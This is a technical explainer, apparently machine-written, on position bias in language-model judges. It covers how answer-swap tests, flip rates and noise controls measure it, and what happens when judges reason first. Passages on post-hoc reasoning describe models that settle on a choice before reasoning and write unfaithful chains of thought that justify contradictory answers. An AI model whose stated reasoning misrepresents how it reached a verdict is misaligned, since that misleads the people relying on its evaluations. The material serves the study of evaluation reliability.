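# Position bias in language-model judges that reason before choosing, and how swapping the answers tests for it

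## What a reasoning judge does and why the order of answers can matter

A pairwise judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers to it, then names the better answer or declares a tie. Researchers turned to such judges because paying people to compare answers is slow and expensive, and because open-ended answers, such as travel posts or advice, have no answer key for a program to check them against. The verdict should depend only on the content of the answers, but in practice it also depends on which one comes first. Position bias is a systematic tendency to favor the first answer, or the second, regardless of quality.

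Many judges now write out their reasoning, called a rationale, before they decide. A rationale can run from two sentences to several pages. It is hard to say whether writing one weakens or strengthens position bias.

Suppose a judge has to choose between two answers to the prompt "How do I keep cut basil fresh?" One answer recommends standing the stems in a glass of water on the counter. The other recommends wrapping the bunch in a damp paper towel and keeping it away from the coldest part of the fridge. Someone runs the judge twice, changing only the order of the answers.

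| Shown first | The judge's rationale | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Glass of water | "The first answer is simple and needs nothing special." | Glass of water |
| Paper towel | "The first answer is more careful and warns about the cold." | Paper towel |

Each rationale reads well on its own. Only the second run shows that the judge chose the same position both times, even though the answers had been swapped. Much the same thing happened when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave GPT-4 two answers about business etiquette in Japan. In one order, GPT-4 praised the first answer for its wider range of topics, citing dress code and language. After the swap, it praised the other answer, which now came first, for the same reason, citing forms of address and eye contact.

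### Where the verdicts go

Judges are most visibly used in benchmarks, where they compare one model's answers with another's and the share of wins becomes a score. A single wrong verdict barely changes that score, but a bias toward one slot changes it a lot if the same model always occupies that slot. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had ChatGPT compare its own answers on 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a much smaller open model. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answers came first and 82.5% when they came second, so the order determined the winner. The problem also appeared in a later model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the response shown first won most of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. The same happened on 17 of 29 questions with GPT-4.1-mini, which chance could explain.

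Developers also use judges to produce preference labels, which record which of two answers is better, and train other models on them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists position bias among the inherent weaknesses of AI-generated labels. A wrong label pushes the trained model toward the worse answer, and usually nobody reads the label again. If the answers were in random order, position bias acts like noise in the data, but if one source's answers always came second, it skews the labels for or against that source.

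In the third use, the judge helps train another model. A generative reward model is a judge that generates text and whose verdict or score serves as a training signal, whereas an ordinary reward model outputs only a number. *IRPM* (2026) lists several generative ones, among them RM-R1, RRM and J1, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before judging. A model in training cannot choose whether its answer appears first or second, so it cannot exploit position bias the way it might exploit a judge's fondness for long answers. But it does repeatedly receive reward that has nothing to do with what it wrote. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes this problem in a pairwise generative reward model for creative writing. After its first round of fine-tuning, the reward model tended to score the later response higher, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored the earlier one about 60% of the time.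 The reward model's average preference drifted toward an even split during reinforcement learning, but it kept fluctuating from batch to batch until the developers added a correction for position.

### Four ways to get a verdict

The kind of judge that uses the least compute gives only a verdict. AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used benchmark, uses this kind and computes its headline win rate from the probabilities that the judge assigns to a single output token. A second kind gives its verdict and then explains it. A third writes a short rationale before its verdict, usually because it is prompted to. The fourth is a reasoning model, which is trained to produce a long thinking trace before it answers. In that trace, it may draft a view, go back on it and check details before giving its verdict.

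These four differ in how much text comes before the verdict. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends only on the tokens already there. Write *x* for the prompt with its two answers in a given order, *v* for the verdict and *r* for the rationale. A judge that decides first draws *v* from P(*v* | *x*) and then writes an explanation. That explanation cannot affect the verdict, though the instruction to explain later could, since it is part of *x*. Wang and colleagues made this point in 2023 in criticizing the judging template then in common use, which put two scores on the first line and the explanation underneath.

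When the rationale comes first, the probability of a verdict becomes a sum over all the rationales the judge might have written:

P(*v* | *x*) = Σ<sub>r</sub> P(*r* | *x*) · P(*v* | *x*, *r*)

When a judge reasons before choosing, the order of the answers can affect its verdict in two ways. It can affect the final choice directly, as it can without reasoning, if the judge still favors one position after reading its own rationale. It can also affect which rationale the judge writes. A rationale that prevents the first effect might do nothing to prevent the second.

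The four kinds are harder to separate in practice because judges do not always follow instructions. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) instructed small open models to reply with exactly one character. On about half of the pairs in JudgeBench, a set of mostly technical questions, Qwen3-8B would have begun with something other than a verdict in at least one of the two orders. They pooled 924 such cases from three Qwen3 judges. When they took the more probable verdict token at the first position anyway, the preferred answer changed with the order in 89.7% of cases, nearly always because the judge had picked whichever answer came first both times. When they let the judge write and then read off its verdict, the preferred answer changed in 47.5% of cases.

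That large gap suggests that text before the verdict can influence the verdict. But it comes from pairs on which the judge had no verdict ready and its accuracy was near chance either way. In the same study, Qwen3-4B opened with one letter and then argued its way to the other on 5.5% of the checked pairs, while Llama-3.1-8B did so on none.

### Why the two slots are not equal

The left-to-right design that prevents a late explanation from affecting the choice also makes the two answer slots different. In the standard transformers behind these models, the causal mask lets each token draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. The model can therefore use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) traces position bias to this mask and to the position encoding, which marks where each token is in the text. The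 other parts of the network treat a text the same wherever it appears. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that the mask biases attention toward early tokens and that this bias grows over the layers, while common position encodings reduce attention to distant tokens.

None of this predicts which position a given judge will favor. Using the same template for both models, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to favor the first answer and ChatGPT the second. Zheng and colleagues, who suspected that training data as well as architecture causes the bias, found that GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT) strongly favored the first. They used different prompts and answer pairs from Wang's, and either difference could explain the reversal.

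### The first measurements

To make the test hard, Zheng and colleagues used pairs of similar answers, which they got by calling GPT-3.5 twice for each of the 80 opening questions in MT-bench, their benchmark of open-ended questions. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same result in both orders | Favored the first answer | Favored the second answer | Unusable output |
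|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

The judges behind these numbers were writing rationales, although people often cite the numbers as the position bias of plain judges. The default prompt included instructions to begin with a short explanation and to avoid position bias. Zheng and colleagues also tried a shorter prompt without either instruction, and consistency fell to 22.5% for Claude-v1, 38.8% for GPT-3.5 and 62.5% for GPT-4. With 80 questions, those drops amount to one question for Claude-v1, two for GPT-4 and about six for GPT-3.5. Because the shorter prompt removed both instructions, we can't attribute even the GPT-3.5 drop to the missing rationale.

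The similarity of the answers mattered far more. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model, it gave the same result in both orders 98.8% of the time. Most of the inconsistency occurs in near-tie pairs, where the answers are so close in quality that the choice depends mostly on order or chance.

To reduce position bias, Wang and colleagues had the judge write its rationale, which they called evaluation evidence, before giving its scores. With one such judgment per pair, ChatGPT's agreement with the majority of three human annotators rose from 44.4% to 52.6%, and GPT-4's rose from 52.7% to 56.5%. Individual annotators averaged 71.7%. The researchers also measured how often the result changed when the answers were swapped. For ChatGPT, this rate fell from 82.5% to 35.0% when it scored the answers, but only from 50.0% to 42.5% when it named the better one, as a pairwise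 judge does. Both reductions came from sampling several evidence-first judgments and combining them. Combining judgments steadies the verdict whether or not the evidence helps, so these reductions do not isolate the effect of writing the evidence first.

### Two opposing expectations

Writing a rationale may reduce position bias, because a judge that has to list what each answer gets right and wrong then has something other than position to go on. Results from related tasks support this. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions and moved the correct option through all four places. For the largest Qwen3 model, accuracy in the best and worst places differed by 12.1 points when it answered directly, and by 2.7 points when the prompt included "Let's think step by step". Position had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2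 in thinking mode. But the step-by-step prompt left GPT-5.2's gap at 3.6 points, and the gap for DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking mode rose from 1.6 to 3.4.

A multiple-choice question, though, has a correct option for the reasoning to find, unlike a choice between two decent answers about basil. The closest judging task is grading mathematics. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve the problem itself before grading, and the number of wrong answers it accepted fell from 14 in 20 to 6 in 20. Even so, in many cases it copied a mistake from the answers it was grading into its own solution.

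The opposite expectation, based on that kind of leakage, is that the judge may favor a slot as soon as it has read the prompt and then write a rationale to justify that choice. This is usually called post-hoc reasoning, which *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) defines as reasoning produced after the conclusion is already settled. Writing the rationale could leave the bias unchanged but harder to detect, or turn a slight preference into a confident verdict.

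There is decent evidence that models can settle on a choice before they write out their reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two reasoning models deciding whether to call an external tool. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activations could predict the decision with high confidence before the first word of the thinking trace, and this early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the trace more than 80% of the time. When the researchers pushed the activations toward the other decision, the trace often contained arguments for the new choice.

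Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used a test closer to swapping the answers. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, changing facts or standards between the two arguments to justify each answer. By a strict criterion, this happened on 13.5% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it happened on 1.84% without extended thinking and 0.04% with it. The study therefore gives some support to the first expectation, although it best illustrates the second.

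A judge may settle on its choice early for some pairs of answers and work it out while reasoning for others. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked when a reasoning model's final answer could be read from its activations. On easy recall questions, the answer was readable almost from the start, and much of the trace added nothing. On graduate-level science questions, it emerged gradually as the model worked. It isn't clear which case a near-tie between two answers resembles, because the choice is hard but more reasoning may reveal little.

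Training does not obviously ensure that a judge's reasoning supports its verdict. In the standard setup that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes, a generative reward model receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if not. A poor rationale that ends in the right verdict therefore receives full reward, and the paper also documents rationales that do not fit their verdicts.

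None of these experiments measured whether a rationale changes the flip rate, the share of pairs for which a judge's preferred answer changes when the two answers swap places. In the mathematics test, GPT-4 saw the answers in both orders, but Zheng and colleagues counted only the wrong answers it accepted. A more direct test would use the same judge and the same pairs, and vary only the text before the verdict. The open questions are whether the flip rate goes down or up, and whether the change comes from a different bias toward one position or only from steadier verdicts.

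## How order effects are measured, and how bias is told from noise

A swap test produces two verdicts for every pair of answers. If the judge must name a winner each time, each pair has one of three results: the same answer wins in both orders, the first slot wins both times, or the second slot wins both times. Let *S*, *F* and *L* (for "last") be the numbers of pairs with each result, so the total number of pairs is *N* = *S* + *F* + *L*. The two basil answers, where the judge preferred whichever came first, would add one to *F*.

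Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders. It keeps the same winner on 62 pairs, picks the first slot both times on 30 and the second slot both times on 8. A trusted label marks the better answer in each pair, and *C* = 48 of the 62 stable winners match it.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | (*F* + *L*) / *N* | 38% |
| Position consistency | *S* / *N* | 62% |
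| First slot's share of verdicts | (*S* + 2*F*) / 2*N* | 61% |
| Directional bias | (*F* − *L*) / *N* | 22 points |
| Position-consistent accuracy | *C* / *N* | 48% |
| Average accuracy | (2*C* + *F* + *L*) / 2*N* | 67% |

A stable pair gives each slot one win, because the winning answer comes first in one order and second in the other. The first slot therefore gets 62 wins from the stable pairs and 60 from the pairs where it won twice, for 122 of 200 verdicts, or 61%. That share is 11 points above one half, and the directional bias is twice that, or 22 points, so both figures can describe the same judge.

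Flips toward the first slot and flips toward the second both raise the flip rate, but they cancel out in the directional bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on pairs of summaries and found that the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's result in 908 cases. Haiku chose the answer in the second slot in both orders in 794 of these cases, and the answer in the first slot in both orders in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-affected cases, of which 68 went to the second slot and 38 to the first. Each judge's remaining cases fitted neither pattern. Haiku's order sensitivity was almost entirely a lean toward the second slot, while most of DeepSeek's clear flips canceled out.

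### Accuracy in one order and in both

On a flipped pair, the judge is right once and wrong once. For forced choices, this gives a simple identity:

average accuracy = *C*/*N* + ½ · (*F* + *L*)/*N* = position-consistent accuracy + ½ · flip rate

In the example, 48% plus half of 38% is 67%. The same average can hide very different judges.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Flipped | Wrong in both orders | Average accuracy |
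|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flips | 67% | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Worked example | 48% | 38% | 14% | 67% |
| Flips as often as possible | 34% | 66% | 0% | 67% |

Position-consistent accuracy ranks the last judge far below the first, even though the last judge is right whenever it picks the same winner in both orders. A swap test would expose every pair on which the last judge can err, but the first judge makes mistakes that no swap test can detect. Because this stricter measure combines how often a judge is stable with how often its stable verdicts are right, it helps to see the two separately.

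Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, score judges by the stricter measure, position-consistent accuracy, which they call consistent accuracy. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) calls it pair accuracy and also reports accuracy on a single random ordering, which on average equals the average accuracy above. Chance is 50% for average accuracy but 25% for position-consistent accuracy, because a judge that tosses a coin each time is right in both orders on only a quarter of pairs. A judge that always picks the first answer also has an average accuracy of 50%, but its position-consistent accuracy is zero.

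Labels also make it possible to measure direction by comparing the judge's accuracy in the two orders. In the example, the judge is right on 78% of pairs when the better answer comes first (48 + 30) and on 56% when it comes second (48 + 8). The 22-point gap is again the directional bias. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), a test in which models compare speech recordings, reports an average gap of 29.4 points in favor of the second position for one model, SpeechJudge. The benchmark allows ties, so its gap only approximates the directional bias.

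### Probabilities instead of verdicts

Some judges supply a probability for each verdict, and these show shifts that are too small to change the winner. For one answer in a pair, let *a* be the probability that the judge prefers it when it comes first, and *b* the probability that the judge prefers it when it comes second. Over *N* pairs:

mean absolute gap = (1/*N*) Σ |*a* − *b*|

mean squared gap = (1/*N*) Σ (*a* − *b*)²

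The average of *a* − *b*, without the absolute value or the square, is the directional bias. The difference is the same whichever of the two answers *a* and *b* refer to.

Suppose swapping the answers changes a judge's probability that a particular answer is better from 0.95 to 0.60 in one pair, and from 0.52 to 0.48 in another. If the judge picks the answer it rates more likely to be better, only the second verdict flips, although the order had far more influence on the first pair. The absolute gaps are 0.35 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.195. The mean squared gap is 0.062, nearly all of it from the first pair, because squaring gives large shifts more weight. If a judge reports only probabilities of 0 or 1, the mean absolute gap and the mean squared gap both equal the flip rate.

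### How often chance alone can reverse a verdict

A flip rate of 38% does not show why the winners changed. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) sets out two simple models of reversal, one based on noise and one on position.

In the noise model, the judge has a preferred answer and picks it with probability *p*, whatever the order. The winner changes if the judge picks its preferred answer in the first run and the other answer in the second, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or if it does the reverse, which is equally likely:

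flip rate from noise = 2*p*(1 − *p*) = ½ − 2(*p* − ½)²

This reaches its maximum of 50% when *p* is one half, meaning the judge has no real preference. The limit also holds if *p* differs from pair to pair, since the average of rates that are all at most 50% can't exceed 50%.

In the position model, the judge ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability *q*. The winner changes if the judge picks the first slot twice or the second slot twice:

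flip rate from position = *q*² + (1 − *q*)² = ½ + 2(*q* − ½)²

This is never below 50%, and it rises to 100% if the judge always picks the same slot.

A flip rate clearly above 50% therefore rules out this kind of noise as the whole explanation. A rate below 50% is ambiguous, because a real judge can follow the content on some pairs and the position on others. For example, a flip rate of 42% could come from a judge with no position bias that picks its preferred answer 70% of the time, or from a judge that decides 58% of pairs consistently on content and picks whichever answer comes first on the other 42%.

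Awuni and colleagues mainly studied whether judges favor answers from their own model family. Four open-weight judges, none of them a reasoning model, compared answers to 194 prompts in both orders and gave 9,312 verdicts. The noise column in the table shows the first formula's results for the two flip rates that the formula can explain.

| Judge | Flip rate | If position alone caused the flips | If noise alone caused the flips |
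|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 78.8% | Picks one slot 88% of the time | Impossible |
| Yi 1.5 | 53.4% | Picks one slot 63% of the time | Impossible |
| Llama 3.1 | 47.3% | Impossible | Picks its preferred answer 62% of the time |
| Qwen 2.5 | 42.1% | Impossible | Picks its preferred answer 70% of the time |

Gemma's rate is far above the limit for noise. Yi's exceeds it by only about 40 of 1,164 pairs. For Llama and Qwen, Awuni and colleagues conclude that the flip rate alone cannot distinguish noise from mild position bias.

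The direction of the flips can distinguish bias from noise, and the paper reports enough to infer it. Across the four judges, the first slot won 77.8% of verdicts, a directional bias of about 56 points. The overall flip rate was 55.4%. Directional bias cannot exceed the flip rate when every verdict is a forced choice, but rounding and a few ties could explain the small excess here. Nearly all the flips must therefore have favored the first slot. Llama and Qwen are unlikely to be exceptions, since noise would have sent about half of their flips to the second slot. The mixed judge, which is consistent on some pairs and follows position on the rest, fits these numbers much better.

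The same check works on the invented example, whose flip rate of 38% is well within the limit for noise. But if noise had caused the 38 flips, each would have been equally likely to favor either slot, and a split as uneven as 30 to 8 would occur about once in 2,000 tries.

Order effects in opposite directions can cancel out in a measure of directional bias. For example, a judge might reliably favor the first slot on coding questions and the second on essays. Its directional bias could then be zero even though order decided every verdict.

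### The missing control

To find out how much of the flip rate is noise, researchers need to run the judge again with the answers in the same order. Many swap tests run the judge only once in each order and count every change as an effect of position, although some verdicts might have changed even if the order had stayed the same.

The earlier probabilities show what the extra runs add. Let *a* and *b* now stand for how often the judge would pick an answer over many runs, when the answer comes first and when it comes second. If the runs are independent, then:

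disagreement between opposite orders = *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)

disagreement within the same order, averaged over the two orders = *a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (*a* − *b*)². The flip rate minus the same-order disagreement rate, averaged over all pairs, is therefore the mean squared gap between *a* and *b*. It is positive whenever order shifts the probabilities, even if the shifts go in different directions on different pairs.

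The result can understate the order effect. Suppose that *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6 on every pair. The flip rate is 44%, and two runs in the same order disagree 40% of the time. The difference is only 4 points, even though moving an answer into the first slot raises its chance of winning by 20 points. Subtracting the noise shows that an order effect exists, but the directional bias better indicates its size when the shifts all go one way.

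*Language Model Council* (2024) repeated the comparisons in both orders and averaged consistency over every combination of runs to remove spurious inconsistency. Averaging makes the estimate steadier, but the estimate still counts random variation as inconsistency. A judge with no position bias that picks its preferred answer 60% of the time would be consistent in only 52% of combinations. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) measure repetition stability and position consistency separately, and conclude from tests of 15 judges that position bias is not due to chance.

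*Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) ran the control in a related task, where a judge decides whether two research hypotheses are equivalent. On 180 pairs, repeating the judgment in the same order changed no decisions, and reversing the order changed five. The order effect is small, but hardly any of it can be noise. On another set of pairs, reversing the order changed seven decisions under each of three prompts. The seven pairs that changed with the full scoring rubric were all different from the seven that changed without any rubric, so prompts with the same flip rate can be affected by order on entirely different pairs.

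### How much verdicts vary when nothing changes

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured this variation on a large scale. Four judges compared ten models' answers with a fixed reference answer, repeating each comparison ten times with the answers in the same order. The temperature was 0, a setting at which a model should always choose its most probable next token and so produce the same text every time. The judges wrote an explanation before each verdict. The table shows how often two runs of the same comparison gave different verdicts on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

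| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The variation was concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the rest, pairs of runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The other judges had similar disagreement rates, from 34% to 40%, on the comparisons where their verdicts varied. The judges differed mainly in how many comparisons had varying verdicts.

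Ayyagari suspects that judges' answers to repeated requests vary because of small numerical differences in how cloud servers process them, but did not test the causes. The provider may also have returned stored answers to some repeated requests, which would make the measured rates of variation too low, perhaps more so for some judges than for others.

Ayyagari also ran a small swap test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared answers from a stronger and a weaker Gemini model on 80 prompts. Haiku's same-order disagreement was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and both judges preferred the same model overall in both orders. Ayyagari concludes that this rules out position bias for that pair of models. The matching noise rates do not support that conclusion, because a judge that picks the first slot 98% of the time has identical noise in both orders and still reverses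 nearly every verdict. The stable overall winner is better evidence, but it shows only that any bias was too weak to overcome the difference in quality. Ayyagari acknowledges that a bias could remain on near-tie pairs.

A judge can give stable verdicts across repeated runs and still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen3-8B had the highest test-retest reliability of the judges, 0.992 out of 1, but was also among the most position-biased.

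*The Coin Flip Judge?* used more runs, 50 for each of 29 questions, at temperature 1, which lets the model sample less probable tokens. Its "flip rate" is the share of runs whose verdict differs from the most common one. The flip rate averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were only 4% and 6%, so a few questions accounted for most of the instability. These figures are not directly comparable with Ayyagari's, because at a flip rate of 20%, two runs chosen at random give different verdicts about 32% of the time.

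More seriously, the study shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so its figures mix noise with position effects. A perfectly repeatable judge that always picked the first slot would split its votes about evenly between the two answers and score close to 50%. At temperature 0, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, and the paper attributes what remained to numerical variation in the provider's systems. If the order still changed between those runs, position bias could also explain it, particularly on the question where GPT-4.1-mini's rate was 50%.

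The paper is also unclear about what a verdict for "A" means. In one place A is the answer shown first, and in another it is the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote. The second reading fits the low flip rates better, because under the first, a judge that stuck to one answer while the order was shuffled would seem to change its verdict about half the time. But under the second reading, the 21 of 29 questions on which GPT-4o-mini mostly chose A show a preference for certain answers, possibly its own, and are not evidence of a bias toward the first slot.

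Newer judges still change their verdicts when the order changes. In *CodeHOI* (2026), four current models from Anthropic and OpenAI, all set to high reasoning effort, compared animations of hands handling objects. Reversing the order changed their preference on 11.7% to 20.0% of pairs. Those rates are higher than any in Ayyagari's table, but the judges and tasks differ, so the gap between the two sets of rates doesn't measure bias. Measuring it would require having the same judges compare the same pairs again in the same order.

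### Why sampled rationales make repeats more important

When a judge gives only a verdict and its token probabilities are available, a single run in each answer order shows how strongly it leans toward each answer. If the judge writes a rationale first, the verdict probabilities apply only to that rationale, and another rationale for the same prompt might have led to the other answer.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much a short rationale narrows these probabilities, using the standard deviation of the judgment distribution with judgments scaled from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o ranked pairs from MT-bench, the average standard deviation was 0.114 without a rationale and 0.012 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.331 without and 0.186 with. They attribute the drop to the model committing to one line of reasoning and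 losing its initial uncertainty. A judge can therefore appear almost certain at the end of each run but reach different judgments across runs. Detecting this requires sampling several rationales in each order.

Without those samples, a change in how the judge runs can look like a change in bias. Suppose a judge has a 55% chance of picking the first slot on a set of near-tie pairs. If the software always takes the more probable verdict, the judge picks the first slot every time and the flip rate is 100%. If the software samples the verdict, the flip rate is 50.5% and the directional bias is 10 points. An experiment comparing a verdict-only judge at temperature 0 with a judge that samples a rationale could therefore find that the flip rate halved, even if both had the same underlying probability of picking the first slot.

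Reducing noise can also raise the flip rate. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that a majority vote over 11 runs was enough, on average, to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. For example, a judge that picks the first slot 70% of the time on near-tie pairs has a flip rate of 58% with one run in each order. With a majority vote over 11 runs in each order, the majority picks the first slot 92% of the time, and the flip rate rises to 86%. If a rationale reduces noise in a similar way, it could raise the flip rate without increasing the underlying bias.

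### How ties change the numbers

Many judges are also allowed to declare a tie, so the three-way count at the start of this section doesn't cover every case. A judge might choose an answer in one order and declare a tie in the other. Ayyagari counts any such change as a flip when comparing runs, while Awuni and colleagues count only pairs with two different winners.

Whether a change to or from a tie counts as disagreement affects how much disagreement chance can produce. If it counts, a judge that picks at random from three equally likely outcomes will disagree with itself in two-thirds of paired runs, which is the maximum for noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that 56% of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on one question differed from the most common verdict, which was a tie. The paper calls this worse than an even split, but with three possible outcomes the share can reach two-thirds.

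*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counts an answer pair as inconsistent unless the second verdict exactly mirrors the first. Llama3-8B was inconsistent on 76.2% of pairs, which is more than this kind of noise alone could produce, whether or not the judge could declare ties. The study also found rates of 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which noise could produce.

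Ties also change how much agreement to expect by chance. Suppose a judge ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability *f*, the second with probability *s*, and a tie with probability *t*. The result stays the same after a swap if the judge picks opposite slots in the two runs, or declares a tie in both:

chance agreement = 2*fs* + *t*²

| First slot | Second slot | Tie | Chance agreement |
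|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 66% |

A judge that usually declares a tie can therefore seem quite consistent without reading the answers. For this reason, Kassis (2026), in *MIMEO*, warns against comparing position consistency with 50%. Four judges in that study compared pairs of answers to engineering tasks for the quality of their advice. Their consistency was 72% for GPT-5.6, 70% for Grok 4.6, 54% for Claude Opus 5 and 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last figure is below 50% but close to what random verdicts would give if all three outcomes were equally common. Interpreting it requires knowing how often the judge declared ties.

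A judge can also lower its flip rate just by declaring more ties. If the judge in the worked example called a tie in both orders on all 38 pairs it now flips, its flip rate would fall to zero, but it would still identify the better answer in both orders on only 48 pairs.

Some researchers test for position bias by showing the judge two identical answers, so that a tie is the only correct verdict. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) ran this test in both orders and got only ties. Order did affect the verdicts when only one answer displayed citations, and the paper concludes that this effect depends on the citations and is not a general position bias. Zheng and colleagues also found that judges always declared a tie between identical answers. But a judge can pass this test by detecting that the two texts match, and may still favor one position when two different answers are equally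 good.

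## Experiments that switch the rationale on and off in the same model

The few experiments that switch only the rationale on or off have had different results for position bias. Thinking made a small Qwen model much more consistent when the answers were swapped. Giving a brief explanation barely changed GPT-4o's average sensitivity to order, but concentrated that sensitivity in a few cases where its judgment reversed almost completely. Explaining first increased position bias in four small models choosing between investments, and reversed its direction in one of them.

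### Thinking mode in Qwen3-4B

Qwen3 models can answer with or without a thinking trace, so the same weights can be tested as a judge in both modes. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using the same prompts for both modes. They measured the 4-billion-parameter model's position consistency on 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels one answer in each pair as better.

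| Category | Consistency without thinking | Consistency with thinking | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.25% | 95.25% | 0 |
| Chat Hard | 72.81% | 80.04% | +7.23 |
| Safety | 88.92% | 93.38% | +4.46 |
| Reasoning | 76.44% | 96.40% | +19.96 |
| Average | 83.36% | 91.27% | +7.91 |

Almost two-thirds of the average gain comes from the Reasoning category, made up of math and programming problems, where a judge can check the work. In the Chat category, which covers ordinary requests, the judge flipped on fewer than 5% of pairs without thinking, and thinking made no difference.

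Chat Hard includes many pairs in which a polished answer ignores the instruction. Thinking raised accuracy there from 60.1% to 78.8%, far more than it raised consistency. Position-consistent accuracy, estimated by subtracting half the flip rate from the accuracy, rose from 46% to 69%. The share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders fell from 26% to 11%. Thinking therefore mostly corrected mistakes that the judge made regardless of order. The last two comparisons are approximate because they combine accuracies from the full benchmark with flip rates from the sample.

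Jayarao and colleagues did not repeat judgments with the answers in the same order, but another of their tests is a rough substitute for that control. They added an irrelevant sentence to the prompt, for example that one of the assistants volunteers at an animal shelter, and checked whether the verdict stayed the same. The table shows how often the verdict changed in each test.

| Category | Swap, no thinking | Irrelevant sentence, no thinking | Swap, thinking | Irrelevant sentence, thinking |
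|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.8% | 5.3% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Chat Hard | 27.2% | 15.9% | 20.0% | 10.9% |
| Safety | 11.1% | 6.5% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Reasoning | 23.6% | 15.6% | 3.6% | 3.4% |

With thinking off, an irrelevant sentence changed the verdict on 15.6% of Reasoning pairs, so much of the instability that thinking removed in this category had little to do with position. Swapping the answers changed another 8.0% of verdicts without thinking, but only 0.2% with it. In Chat Hard, the additional share changed by swapping fell only from 11.3% to 9.0%, so most of the order effect remained. The true order effects could be larger than these differences, because a sentence about one assistant may itself sway the judge, and subtracting its effect would then remove too much.

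The two modes also used different sampling settings. Without thinking, the temperature was 0.7 and the model sampled from the most probable tokens that together made up 80% of the probability. With thinking, the temperature was 0.6 and the cutoff was 95%. Both settings affect noise, so the trace is not the only thing that changed. It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond this one small model. In the accuracy tests, thinking raised the 0.6-billion-parameter version's score on Chat Hard only from 44.5% to 46.6%.

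*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* ran a similar experiment in reverse. Its judges normally wrote a detailed explanation before the verdict, and a second prompt told them to give only the verdict. Without the explanation, consistency generally got worse on both easy and hard pairs, but on the hard pairs the effect depended on the judge. Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, was about as consistent or more so.

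### A brief rationale in GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B

Wang and colleagues, in their 2025 work on the judgment distribution, measured order effects in probabilities instead of verdicts. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B either named the better answer immediately or first wrote a short explanation comparing the two. For each pair, the researchers scored the judge's preference from 0 to 1 and measured how far it moved when they swapped the answers. The table shows the results when the judge had to pick a winner.

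| Judge and dataset | Mean absolute gap, with rationale | Mean absolute gap, without | Mean squared gap, with rationale | Mean squared gap, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, MT-bench | 0.108 | 0.132 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
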